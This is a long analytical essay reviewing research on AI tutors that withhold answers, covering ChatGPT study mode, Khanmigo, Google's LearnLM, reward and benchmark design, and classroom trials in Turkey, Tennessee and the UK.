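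The extract is too general to show what the experts contributed, and any experienced teacher could have written most of it. OpenAI said that it had built study mode with college students in mind, but if users don't give their level, the prompt has the model aim its explanations at the American 10th grade, where pupils are 15 or 16. Anyone aged 13 or over can use study mode, with a parent's consent if they are under 18. Glenn Kleiman, a senior adviser at Stanford's school of education, asked Langreo whether something designed for college students would suit younger ones. This matters because students who know less about a subject are likely to get less from being asked about it.

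OpenAI also admitted that relying on a prompt would lead to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It had designed study mode to keep guiding students who demand the answer, but a model can fall back on its training when students press it, as Khan Academy had discovered. OpenAI said that it could change a prompt quickly while it learned from students' feedback, and that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. Google had already started training its models to follow teaching instructions.

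### Who is running the lesson?

The founder of an AI tutoring company makes a more specific objection in the blog post *What ChatGPT Study Mode gets right and wrong* (Modern Descartes, 2025). He had built an early prototype that worked much like study mode and spent a month or two learning from it. He liked that the questions kept him active and exposed flaws in his thinking, and that the model could point out things he hadn't known to ask about.

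He complained that the student ends up running the lesson, and compared the model to a tutor who hasn't prepared and is "just winging it". He would seize on what he thought was a key idea, and the model would enthusiastically build on it. Later he would realise that the idea wasn't very important and that he had missed the point of the lesson. On harder problems, the model sometimes adopted his mistake, and its responses became as confused as his own.

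OpenAI's Abhi Muchhal described the same feature as a strength, telling reporters that the company wanted study mode to be "learner-led" and adapt to each student's goals. Both views could be right about different students. Students who know a subject well enough to spot a detour can lead the conversation and benefit from it, but beginners usually can't without being taught how, as Holec and Little recognised.

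The founder had a rival product to sell and his evidence is his own experience, but his remedy is still worth taking seriously. He suggested having a stronger model solve the problem first, then giving the tutor the main points of the solution so it could keep the student on course. This is much like Khan Academy's practice of sending the model the answer and hints. He had less success with planning whole lessons, because an expert has to judge whether the plan is good.

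### Softening the rule

Khan Academy has since changed what Khanmigo is meant to do. Khan wrote in 2026 that the first version had not improved learning as much as many had hoped. One problem was that only about 15 per cent of pupils with access used it, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*.

Khan Academy planned to give all its partner districts a redesigned Khanmigo in the summer of 2026. This version offers help without waiting for pupils to ask, and prompts them to explain how they got an answer. In *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Meyer wonders why something so valuable should have to be pushed on pupils. Khan replies that the old version expected pupils to recognise when they needed help and to know how to ask for it, which was too much for many of them.

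The new version also adjusts its help in ways the three-sentence prompt did not. Khan Academy cites research on help-seeking as its reason for helping pupils differently before and after an attempt. Khanmigo also distinguishes between pupils learning a skill for the first time and pupils reviewing it, and it can offer to go over an earlier skill they haven't mastered. These changes address the objection that beginners can't answer questions about things they don't know.

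The ban on answers has also become narrower, at least in what Khan Academy measures. In its product tests between October 2025 and April 2026, it counted how often Khanmigo gave an answer away before the pupil had submitted one. In one test, the team halved the number of answers given away by changing a separate program that checked the maths in each conversation. The program had been working out the remaining steps as well as checking the pupil's own, which gave Khanmigo a solution it could reveal when a pupil pushed for it. The team limited the program to the steps the pupil had done.

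OpenAI's description has also shifted slightly. Its 2026 help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, lists explaining ideas step by step alongside asking questions, and presents both as additions to "only giving a final answer".

Khan still believes students should struggle, and wrote in 2026 that his team had to make productive struggle "harder to sidestep". But Kapur's productive failure ends with a full explanation, which students don't get from a tutor that never gives the answer. A tutor that changes its help after a student attempts the problem could include that explanation.

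## Can a model be trained to teach in whatever way it is told?

A system prompt can change how a chatbot teaches, but the model may stop following its instructions when a pupil presses it. Developers can also train the model itself to teach. The best-documented attempt is Google's LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model with extra training for education. Google first trained it to teach the way the company and its advisers thought best. Later in 2024, Google instead trained LearnLM to teach in whatever way a developer or teacher asked.

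### Five principles and some model lessons

*Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's team started with prompts. Prompts worked for simple tasks, such as asking for a learner's school grade and adjusting the vocabulary, but the team found most of teaching too subtle to put into instructions, and the results were unreliable.

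To decide what to train for, the team held two workshops in the UK, one with 60 learners, mostly university students, and one with 34 educators, mostly secondary-school science and maths teachers. They interviewed six teachers and academics, and followed three adults through an online Python course while researchers posed as an AI tutor in a chat window. The team also drew on a Google project with Daniel Shiffman, a New York University professor who teaches programming on YouTube.

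Many of these people wanted a tutor that held back answers. The first principle the team took from the educators was "Do not give away solutions prematurely", and the first from Shiffman's project was "Do not just give away the answers". The adults learning Python took pride in working things out for themselves. But the educators also wanted tutors to explain step by step.

The team combined these views with published research and settled on five principles: encourage active learning, manage cognitive load, deepen metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), stimulate curiosity, and adapt to the learner's goals and needs. OpenAI's list of behaviours for study mode, published a year later, includes four of these five. Neither company could have taken its list directly from the research, because one review, cited by Jurenka and colleagues, had found thirty separate principles in just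 nine sources.

They then needed conversations for the model to imitate. They paid human tutors to teach people by text, but the quality was uneven, and the final model did not train on the results. It learned to teach from three other collections:

- AI models played both tutor and learner, and researchers filtered and edited the conversations.
- The team took maths word problems with solutions already written as a series of questions, and made each question a tutor's turn.
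- Teachers helped to write a few "golden conversations" that demonstrated all the behaviours the team wanted. These counted for extra in the final training.

The maths collection taught the model to ask at every step, whether or not a real pupil would have needed an explanation first.

The team tested the tutor on seven benchmarks, which included ratings by learners and teachers and automatic scores from another model. Teachers mostly preferred it to Gemini 1.0 with a tutoring prompt, especially for asking questions and engaging learners. One automatic measure of active learning was "Do not reveal the answer".

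People complained that early versions of the tutor asked needless questions that slowed learners down and frustrated them, so the team trained it to withhold less. Its scores for not giving away answers too quickly then fell. The change was probably an improvement, but it was also a decision about teaching that a few people at Google made for everyone who would use the tutor.

### Google's case for neutrality

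Schools, companies and government agencies wrote to Google after the first report, and the team held more than 20 follow-up interviews. *LearnLM*, the second report, draws three conclusions from them. First, nobody can define ideal tutoring for every age, subject, language, culture, product and philosophy. Behaviour that is good in one setting may be bad in another, so the developer or teacher should specify it. Second, these groups most wanted a model that reliably followed their instructions, even when a student tried to get round them. Third, training a separate model for each product costs too much, and better general models soon overtake such a model.

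Google also had a technical reason for making the teaching behaviour depend on an instruction. A tutor that withholds answers behaves very differently from a general assistant, and training one model to do both could make its behaviour inconsistent. If an instruction specifies which behaviour is wanted, the same model can learn both.

This is a strong case because researchers still disagree about when to explain, and because the right amount of help depends on what a pupil already knows, which a teacher is more likely to know than Google is.

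The method is called pedagogical instruction following. Each training conversation starts with its own system prompt, which describes the teaching in that conversation. In an invented example, a student in two conversations is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20. In the first, the prompt is "Show a full solution to a similar problem, then let the student try," so the tutor solves 2x + 3 = 11 and lets the student try the original problem. In the second, the prompt is "Use guiding questions and never solve the problem," so the tutor asks what is happening to x.

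The model can't predict both replies from the pupil's message alone, so it has to learn to use the prompt. This is why Google avoided vague prompts. If both conversations had begun with "You are a great tutor", the prompt would not have helped the model predict either reply, and the model would have learned to ignore the prompt.

Google then trained the model on raters' judgements of how well replies followed the prompt. This worked much better than examples alone, because raters noticed small differences in how the model interpreted an instruction. The team mixed its teaching data into every stage of Gemini's instruction tuning so that the model would keep its other abilities. Some of the data went into Gemini 2.0.

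In the first of the evaluation's three stages, Google's staff wrote 49 scenarios. In one, a student on a beginners' Python course has written a program to count vowels and consonants, but it wrongly counts punctuation marks and capital vowels as consonants. The student wants a quick fix and says very little. The system prompt tells the tutor to guide the student without giving away code, and says the tutor will be fired if it talks or helps too much.

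Next, experienced tutors played the students. Each tried a scenario with both LearnLM and a rival model, without knowing which was which. Finally, more than 200 other experts read and rated the transcripts.

These readers preferred LearnLM, with an average preference strength of 31 per cent over GPT-4o, 11 per cent over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 per cent over Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced all four, so the ranking is out of date, but the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro still matters because LearnLM was that model with teaching data added. The experts who had played the students, however, showed no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Gemini or Claude. In a smaller study, doctors who taught medicine preferred LearnLM when they read the transcripts, while the medical students who had used it had no clear favourite.

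The extra training made the tutor look better to teachers, but not clearly better to the people it tutored. Neither group's opinion shows whether anyone learned more. Google has since run a classroom trial.

### How neutral is it?

Google claims that its approach "avoids committing our models to any particular definition of pedagogy". This is a mostly fair description of the training method. In one of the medical scenarios, the tutor is told to keep repeating key information and to assume that students have "only absorbed a fraction of what you've said", which is very different from Socratic questioning.

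A model will follow some instructions better than others, depending on which ones it was trained on. Google collected training data for the instructions it saw most often from developers of AI tutors. Many of those developers want tutors that withhold answers, so the training data probably favoured withholding them too. Of the four example scenarios in school and university subjects, two include an instruction not to solve the problem, and none includes an instruction to give a worked example first.

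The evaluation is less neutral than the training. Raters judged every conversation against the same 29 statements, regardless of the instructions in the tutor's system prompt. The statements cover the team's five principles and overall quality.

| Principle | One of the statements | Philosophy it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly" | Constructivism |
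| Cognitive load | "The tutor develops explanations in a logical order" | Explicit instruction |
| Metacognition | The tutor "guides the student to discover their own mistakes" | Constructivism |
| Curiosity | The tutor "tries to stimulate the student's interest and curiosity" | None in particular |
| Adaptation | The tutor "does not withhold information unproductively" | Explicit instruction |

This is a mixture, and most teachers would accept every line of it. It has no statement about whether the tutor demonstrated a method, had the pupil practise alone or reduced its help as the pupil improved. A rater might count some of these things as adapting to the student, but a supporter of explicit instruction would want to measure them directly. If a teacher told LearnLM to begin with the full solution and it did, LearnLM could gain marks for following instructions and lose marks for active learning.

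The report also justifies its method by describing learning as "often a process of discovery", which is a defensible opinion but not a neutral one.

Zhang and colleagues criticise the rubric for being vague about when to help. A tutor must not give answers "too quickly" or withhold them "unproductively", and the rater has to decide where those limits are. One expert who had played a student complained that LearnLM was "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed it, while others praised it for making them work.

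Raters other than Google's experts might have picked a different winner. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) gave 41 university instructors two chatbots that offered advice on teaching. One asked reflective questions and the other made detailed suggestions. Less experienced instructors, who were also more optimistic about AI, favoured the questions, while more experienced and cautious ones favoured the suggestions. The chatbots ran on different models, so style may not fully explain these preferences. Still, Google required its experts to have advanced degrees and at least two years' tutoring experience, and so also chose whose idea of good teaching would count.

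Google gave the tutor a system prompt in every scenario, so the evaluation can't show how LearnLM teaches without one. The training method suggests that it would behave much like ordinary Gemini, because the teaching data always came with instructions. Google describes current AI systems as tuned to present information by default. A pupil who types an equation into a general chatbot would then get a teaching style that no teacher had asked for.

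Google's neutrality also applies mainly to the people who write system prompts, because Gemini prioritizes those prompts over users' requests. In the classroom scenarios, the tutor was supposed to follow the school's instructions even if the student wanted something else. It had some freedom to follow the requests of people studying on their own.

### Training for one philosophy

Other researchers have trained or steered models towards a single way of teaching. For *SocraticLM* (2024), Liu, Huang and colleagues produced 35,000 conversations about primary-school maths by having GPT-4 play a teacher, a student and a "Dean" who checked that the teacher was being Socratic.

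In one problem, Julie read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today. The student thinks she read 12 pages today. The teacher is about to ask for 12 times 2, but the Dean has the teacher ask instead how many pages Julie read today. This question is better because the student now has to decide to multiply.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model on these conversations. Ten annotators compared its replies with GPT-4's and preferred them about 62 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half. The annotators' instructions defined good teaching partly as Socratic style, so the result shows that the model had become more Socratic, but gives little evidence about whether a pupil would learn more. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on a set of maths word problems from 62 to 31 per cent. Accuracy recovered only when the researchers added ordinary problem-solving to the training.

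Productive failure is harder to imitate because the tutor has to let pupils explore without leaving them completely stuck. In *Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring*, Puech, Macina and colleagues (2024) worked with Kapur to write rules for GPT-4o instead of retraining a model. After every message, one prompt has a model classify the pupil's state, such as confused or mistaken in a calculation. The rules then determine the tutor's next aim, such as giving a hint or asking the pupil to formalise an idea, and a second prompt instructs the model to pursue it.

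Seventeen ninth-grade pupils in Singapore each spent 15 minutes with either this tutor or one that had only a general tutoring prompt. On a problem about measuring how consistently footballers play, pupils with the steered tutor came up with an average of 2.6 different approaches, while those with the ordinary tutor came up with no more than one. Pupils also rated the steered tutor less helpful on that problem, at 1.2 out of 3 compared with 2.0 for the ordinary tutor, though only nine answered. One complained that the steered tutor kept asking them to check a correct answer, probably because the system had wrongly identified the pupil's state.

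The study shows that expert rules can make a model follow an unusual strategy. In an earlier test with simulated students, the rules worked better than describing the strategy in words and letting a model choose the next aim. But the researchers did not test what the pupils learned, and the tutor covered only the first half of productive failure, which comes before the explanation.

A third method lets the model practise on simulated pupils and rewards it for good conversations. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, gave each conversation a score:

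reward = s, if all the judges accept the conversation

reward = s − λ, if any judge rejects it

Here s is the share of the simulated pupil's final answers that are correct, from 0 to 1. The judges are AI models that check whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it was helpful as a teacher should be. The penalty λ determines how much their approval matters.

A developer can move the tutor from telling towards withholding by raising one number, λ. If λ is 0, only correct answers count, so the tutor isn't penalised for telling the pupil everything. If λ is greater than 1, a rejected conversation that leaves the pupil getting everything right scores 1 − λ, which is negative and therefore worse than the 0 scored by an approved conversation that leaves the pupil getting everything wrong.

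| Tutor | Conversations in which it gave away the solution | Rise in the simulated pupil's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with λ = 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | 33.1 points |
| SocraticLM | 40.4% | 15.9 points |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 0.9% | 4.3 points |

The right-hand column shows how well a language model, acting as the pupil, answered the same problem again with the conversation in front of it. It could score well by copying, so the column does not measure learning. In the last row, Google's later LearnLM model hardly ever gave away a solution and had the highest score for teaching quality, yet the simulated pupil barely improved. The program that scored teaching quality had been trained to score guidance above answers.

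Some newer systems choose among several methods during the conversation. *AdaTutor* (2026) chooses among six strategies in no fixed order. *PIVOT* (2026) strengthens or weakens seven kinds of tutoring moves by adjusting the model's internal activity as it generates text.

A tutor with many teaching methods can still be built around one philosophy. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (2026) describes a tutor with 16 methods, including direct explanation, worked examples and productive failure. Its designers also gave it an "ask-don't-tell" principle that applies to all of them, which seems hard to reconcile with direct explanation. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) describes a system that learns which topic to teach next but always teaches it through Socratic questions.

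### Keeping to a style

Models now seem able to follow a simple prohibition, such as not giving away the solution, throughout a fairly long conversation. LearnLM 2.0 gave it away in less than 1 per cent of its conversations of up to 16 turns with the simulated pupil. SocraticLM did so in 40 per cent, despite its Socratic training. Real pupils may try harder than simulated ones to get the answer.

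It is harder for a model to do the right thing at the right time. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested models on 75 situations from an intelligent tutoring system and found that GPT-4o followed instructions reliably but tended to give feedback that was too direct. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) examines 676 replies by DeepSeek-V3 that judges had rated worse than a reference reply. In about a quarter of them, the model took a different, often simpler, teaching action from the one it was told to take. For example, it might ask about the pupil's earlier work instead of setting a practice problem.

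Puech and colleagues gave their model fresh instructions after every message, which is one way to stop a model drifting. It also moves most teaching decisions from the model back to rules that people wrote, much as in older tutoring systems. LearnLM's test conversations averaged about 11 tutor turns, and the Singapore sessions lasted 15 minutes. Both are short compared with a school term, in which a tutor following explicit instruction would have to remember how much help a pupil needed last week and give less this week.

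### What the benchmarks reward

Developers improve what they can measure, so a benchmark can spread a teaching philosophy to models whose makers never discussed it. Zhang and colleagues report that MRBench, a benchmark for maths tutors, penalises models for revealing the answer, and that the scoring program in MathTutorBench scores guidance higher than giving the answer away. *FairTutor* (2026) also counts "direct-answer leakage" as a failure. These rules catch a common fault in chatbots, but they apply the same standard whether the pupil is avoiding work or is a beginner who needs to see a solution.

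The productive failure study shows what can go wrong when a tutor is scored on how little it gives away. Puech and colleagues listed the main reasoning steps in each problem and gave the tutor a point for every step the pupil found alone. The tutor got no point if it revealed the step or hinted at it directly. The test with simulated students included a tutor that only asked for the next step and never gave a hint. It averaged 4 out of 4 on both problems, while the carefully designed tutor averaged 3.67 on one and 4 on the other.

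Puech and colleagues recognised that this came from how they defined the score. They also counted how many approaches the students tried, and the tutor that never helped did much worse on that measure. Their scoring rule makes sense for checking whether a tutor follows productive failure, but it would be badly biased as a general test of tutoring. A tutor that gave a beginner a worked example would lose the point for every step it showed, even if the beginner could then solve the next five problems alone.

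Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this in TutorMoments by asking teachers whether each moment called for support or challenge. This is fairer to worked examples, since a demonstration can count as the right support. The results still depend on which teachers they ask, and three tutor turns are too few to show whether the pupil can manage without the tutor afterwards. Governments will face the same choices if they set their own tests, as England plans to do.

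## Do tutors that withhold answers teach better?

A transcript shows whether a tutor gave the answer away, but to find out whether withholding it helped pupils learn more, researchers have to test them without the tutor. Many studies never do. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of tutors that run on language models. Researchers judged the quality of the teaching in 77 of them but measured any result for the learner or the task in only 34. Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor's success in keeping to a limit on help is not evidence that anyone learns from it.

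A few randomised trials test pupils without the tutor. Most were designed to find out whether an AI tutor works at all, so the groups usually differed in more than whether the tutor withheld answers.

### Full answers and hints in a Turkish high school

The trial most relevant to withholding answers took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. In each session, a teacher went over a topic and solved examples on the board. The pupils then practised similar problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

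The classes differed only in the practice period. Some had only their notes and textbooks. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4 that was told to help with the problem and "follow the student's instructions carefully". A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a much longer prompt. It had to ask pupils for their working before helping and start with as little information as possible. It could give a struggling pupil the next step, but never the full solution. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, includes both prompts.

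The table shows the average marks out of 100 for pupils with books, and adds the estimated effect of each chatbot.

| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48 per cent and lowered exam marks by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks and left exam marks almost unchanged.

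The pupils with GPT Base seem to have copied from it. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" When the researchers put that question to GPT Base ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. If its mistakes had caused the harm by teaching pupils faulty methods, they should have done especially badly on exam questions that matched the problems it reasoned wrongly about. The researchers found that its faulty reasoning lowered practice marks a lot but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions. Pupils also let through arithmetic slips that they could have caught by following the working.

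By the same estimates, on problems that GPT Base always got right, the loss on the matching exam question was 3.5 marks out of 100, about two-thirds of the overall loss, though this figure is too imprecise to rule out no loss. These problems show roughly what to expect from a chatbot that makes no mistakes. This matters because current models rarely get school maths wrong, so a pupil today would mostly be copying correct solutions.

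This is good evidence that a chatbot can lead pupils to offload the thinking they were meant to practise. It is weaker evidence for withholding answers, because GPT Tutor's prompt also contained the correct solution, the mistakes teachers expected and advice on responding to each. The two chatbots therefore also differed in accuracy and in how much they used the teachers' expertise. Testing a third chatbot that had the same notes but could give the solution would have separated the effect of withholding answers from the effects of these other differences.

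The trial also doesn't compare Socratic questioning with explicit instruction. Every class had just watched a teacher work through examples, so GPT Tutor's hints were guided practice after an explanation, as Archer and Hughes would recommend. GPT Base solved the pupil's problem, leaving the pupil nothing to practise. A supporter of explicit instruction could have predicted both results.

GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but pupils who practised with it did no better in the exam than those who used a textbook. Given the margin of error, a gain of more than about two marks out of 100 is unlikely. Pupils with GPT Tutor still believed it had improved their exam results, and those with GPT Base didn't notice that they had done worse. The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial didn't measure what pupils remembered later.

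### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

The longest trial of an answer-withholding tutor is of Khanmigo. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, through the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Pupils below grade level in maths already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo, which gave hints, questions and steps when pupils asked for help. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software without an AI tutor.

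The programme raised scores on a standardised maths test by 1.3 percentile ranks per term. This comes to about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, or 0.08 in the second year alone. These averages include pupils who had left the remedial sessions because their scores had improved. The estimated gain for a pupil who took part throughout the second year is 0.14 standard deviations. The evidence for a gain is only moderately strong, since the result per term is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance and the first year's effect was close to zero. Results from the state's tests are still to come.

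Khan Academy's exercises could have produced this gain without Khanmigo. Pupils in the trial gained about 0.007 standard deviations for each hour they practised. Oreopoulos and Low compare this with a study by Taryn Eames and colleagues (2026), which estimated the gains from Khan Academy practice without the AI tutor at about 0.005 per hour on average, and nearly 0.009 in the classrooms that used their time best. The trial's figure falls between the two, but its margin of error runs from about zero to 0.015, so the comparison can't rule out that Khanmigo helped.

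The records of what pupils typed are more persuasive. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to exercises for 563 pupils in the second year. Almost all of them, 96 per cent, tried Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. (An exercise session runs from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.)

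The messages themselves contained little mathematics:

- 39.4 per cent were numbers or short phrases in reply to Khanmigo's questions.
- 24.2 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts.
- 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.
- 12.6 per cent were minimal, such as "idk" or a request for the answer.
- 9.3 per cent had nothing to do with the exercise, such as requests for jokes.

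Oreopoulos and Low point out that the short replies could mean pupils are making minimal effort, or that they are cooperating with a tutor that asks one small question after another.

One of the researchers' other arguments is less convincing. Among pupils in the programme, those who chatted more with Khanmigo gained slightly more, but the link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the number of skills each pupil had mastered. They take this as a sign that the gains came from practice. But a useful conversation would help a pupil master skills, so adjusting for mastery would hide the conversation's effect.

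The trial can't show whether pupils ignored Khanmigo because it withheld answers, since no group had a version that gave them. Some pupils certainly resented the withholding. In one exchange, which the researchers paraphrased, a pupil asked for the answer because they had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in doing it again. But pupils who have given up on Khanmigo can't be told apart from pupils who never wanted help, because neither group sends any messages.

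The researchers attributed the low use of the tutor to pupils' reluctance to seek help. Khan similarly told Chalkbeat that the study had highlighted "how much motivation matters". The effort of opening the tutor doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open automatically shortly after the page loaded, and the researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it.

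### Help that arrives after every mistake

A second experiment in the same district brought the help to the pupils. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested NUMI, a maths practice platform they had built for the purpose. In March 2026, nearly 7,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 used it for one class period, and most took a four-question test about a week later. Two questions covered the topic each pupil had practised, and two covered a topic that only other pupils had practised.

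All the pupils could watch a short video before working on problems. The researchers randomly gave about half of them an AI tutor. When pupils without the tutor got a problem wrong, NUMI showed them a worked solution. The tutor instead took pupils through the solution step by step after their first mistake. After later mistakes, it alternated between doing this and having them review the solution. Before an attempt, the tutor could also offer two possible first steps, one based on a common misconception, and ask the pupil to choose.

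This comes close to comparing pupils who read a solution with pupils whom a tutor guides through it, though the tutored pupils also saw some complete solutions. It doesn't compare explaining first with asking questions first, because both groups watched the video before starting the problems and got help with mistakes after attempting an answer.

The researchers added a mastery rule for a random half of the pupils, both among those with the tutor and among those without it. These pupils had to get three problems right in a row before moving on. The idea was that a pupil who must solve the next problem alone has a reason to understand the help instead of just clicking through it.

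Among pupils under the mastery rule, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to solve the next problem correctly after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer but took nearly three minutes longer. Because the class period was fixed, they got through less of the later material.

A week later, 40.2 per cent of the tutor group answered the question on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0 per cent of the pupils who had only seen worked solutions. The two groups did almost equally well on the equivalent question from the topic they hadn't practised, which makes it less likely that the tutor group had stronger pupils. But a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen if the tutor made no difference, and it was the most favourable of several comparisons. Without the mastery rule, pupils with the tutor did no better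 on the test than pupils without it.

The mastery rule had a large effect on practice but no detectable effect on learning. Among pupils without the tutor, it raised the share who got three answers right in a row on the first exercise from 30 to 58 per cent, but their test scores a week later didn't improve. Some may have got three right by luck, and others may have learned a pattern they soon forgot. A supporter of mastery learning could fairly object that three correct answers is a much lower bar than the one in Bloom's tutoring studies.

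### Socratic questions with a human editor

LearnLM, the Google model that developers can instruct in how to teach, has also been tested in classrooms. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British maths platform Eedi, reports on a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, Eedi gave them either a pre-written hint or a live chat with a tutor, depending on their randomly assigned group.

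In the chats, a second random draw decided whether an expert human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted every message for the expert to approve, edit or replace before the pupil saw it. LearnLM had instructions to be Socratic and guide pupils towards finding their own mistakes. It also had the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it.

| | Ready-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
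|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row is weak evidence of learning, because pupils were answering a question they had just discussed. The second row is a better test because the question was new. Pupils with LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to get it right than those with a human tutor, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Pupils in both kinds of chat succeeded more often than those given hints, but the hints also involved less time and no conversation.

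The interviews suggest that LearnLM asked for pupils' reasoning more than the human tutors did. One tutor said her main goal had been to identify the misconception herself, whereas LearnLM's drafts asked pupils why they had chosen their answer. So the comparison is partly between diagnosing an error for pupils and having them explain it. However, the same tutors handled both kinds of session, and three of the five interviewed said they had learned from the drafts, which would have made the two kinds of session more alike.

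The experts also limited how Socratic the sessions became. They approved 74.4 per cent of the drafts unchanged. Of their edits to the rest, 44.3 per cent adjusted the pace of the conversation to avoid exasperating pupils. One tutor described LearnLM drafting deeper questions after a correct answer, while the pupil's attitude was "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" The trial therefore tested Socratic questioning that an expert could stop, which is different from leaving a pupil alone with a tutor that never gives the answer.

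Rose Wang and colleagues (2025) gave human tutors live suggestions from a language model, and pupils' chance of mastering a topic rose by four percentage points. According to Oreopoulos and colleagues, tutors with these suggestions asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. This is consistent with the idea that guiding questions teach better than giving answers, but the human tutors still decided when to ask them, and the suggestions may have improved the teaching in other ways.

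### Trials that changed something else

Oreopoulos and Low describe a Harvard study by Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which undergraduates took two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed active-learning class and one with an AI tutor built for the course. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, according to a test taken immediately afterwards.

The study changed the whole lesson as well as the teacher, so we can't attribute the result to how much the tutor explained or withheld. It does show that an AI lesson can beat a good alternative, at least in the short term. Harvard physics students may also cope much better with guiding questions than pupils in a remedial maths group.

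The Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* describes a five-month Python course that Chung and colleagues ran in ten Taipei high schools. They gave all the students an AI tutor but varied which problems they got. Half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and for the other half an algorithm chose the difficulty based on their performance and their conversations with the tutor.

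The students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the final exam, which they took without AI. The Mack Institute adds that this may equal six to nine months of extra learning. That is hard to take literally for a five-month course, and it illustrates why Anderson's group distrusted effects in standard deviations. But the comparison isolates the effect of the problems unusually well, because everything else stayed the same. It concerns who sets the order of the problems, which designers can easily overlook when they concentrate on what the tutor says. The students did not choose the order in either group.

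Conversation may not be essential either. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains*, randomly assigned 274 people to work on algebra and statistics problems with help written in advance by ChatGPT, help written in advance by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, but it didn't learn significantly more than the group with human tutors' help. Adak and colleagues also mention a 2024 system in which two AI agents led a conversation from a script that teachers could edit. It held learners' interest better than reading did, but they didn't learn significantly more in the short term. VanLehn et al. (2007) had found much the same with physics dialogues.

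### Does withholding protect learning or drive pupils away?

Withholding answers may protect learning, because pupils who can get the answer may take it and skip the thinking. This interpretation relies mainly on the Turkish trial. Another interpretation, based mainly on the Tennessee trial, is that withholding answers drives pupils away from the tutor, so any gains come from the practice exercises around it. Each trial had other differences that could explain its results.

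| Trial | What differed besides the policy on answers | How learners got help | What learners knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Correct solutions and teachers' notes in one prompt | By typing in a chat window | A teacher had just explained the topic |
| Oreopoulos and Low | The exercises, the software and how it placed pupils | By choosing to write to the tutor | Below grade level |
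| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Help before the first attempt, and time per problem | Automatically after mistakes | Ordinary classes, most with a video first |
| LearnLM and Eedi | Human tutors wrote or checked every message | Automatically after a first wrong answer | Ordinary secondary pupils |
| Kestin and colleagues | The whole lesson | The tutor taught the lesson | Harvard undergraduates |

Pupils lose by copying the solution to the problem in front of them, which is a strong argument for choosing a chatbot that withholds answers over one that gives them. But pupils who used GPT Tutor did no better in the exam than pupils who used books and notes, so a school that had no chatbot would not have improved its exam results by adding one that withheld answers.

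Explanations are not necessarily harmful. Matthias Lehmann and colleagues (2024), whose work on coding classes Oreopoulos and colleagues summarise, found that students who asked a chatbot for explanations tended to learn more, while those who asked it to solve their exercises did not. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because keener students are more likely to ask for explanations. But it fits the distinction between explaining a method and doing the pupil's exercise, which a rule against all answers ignores.

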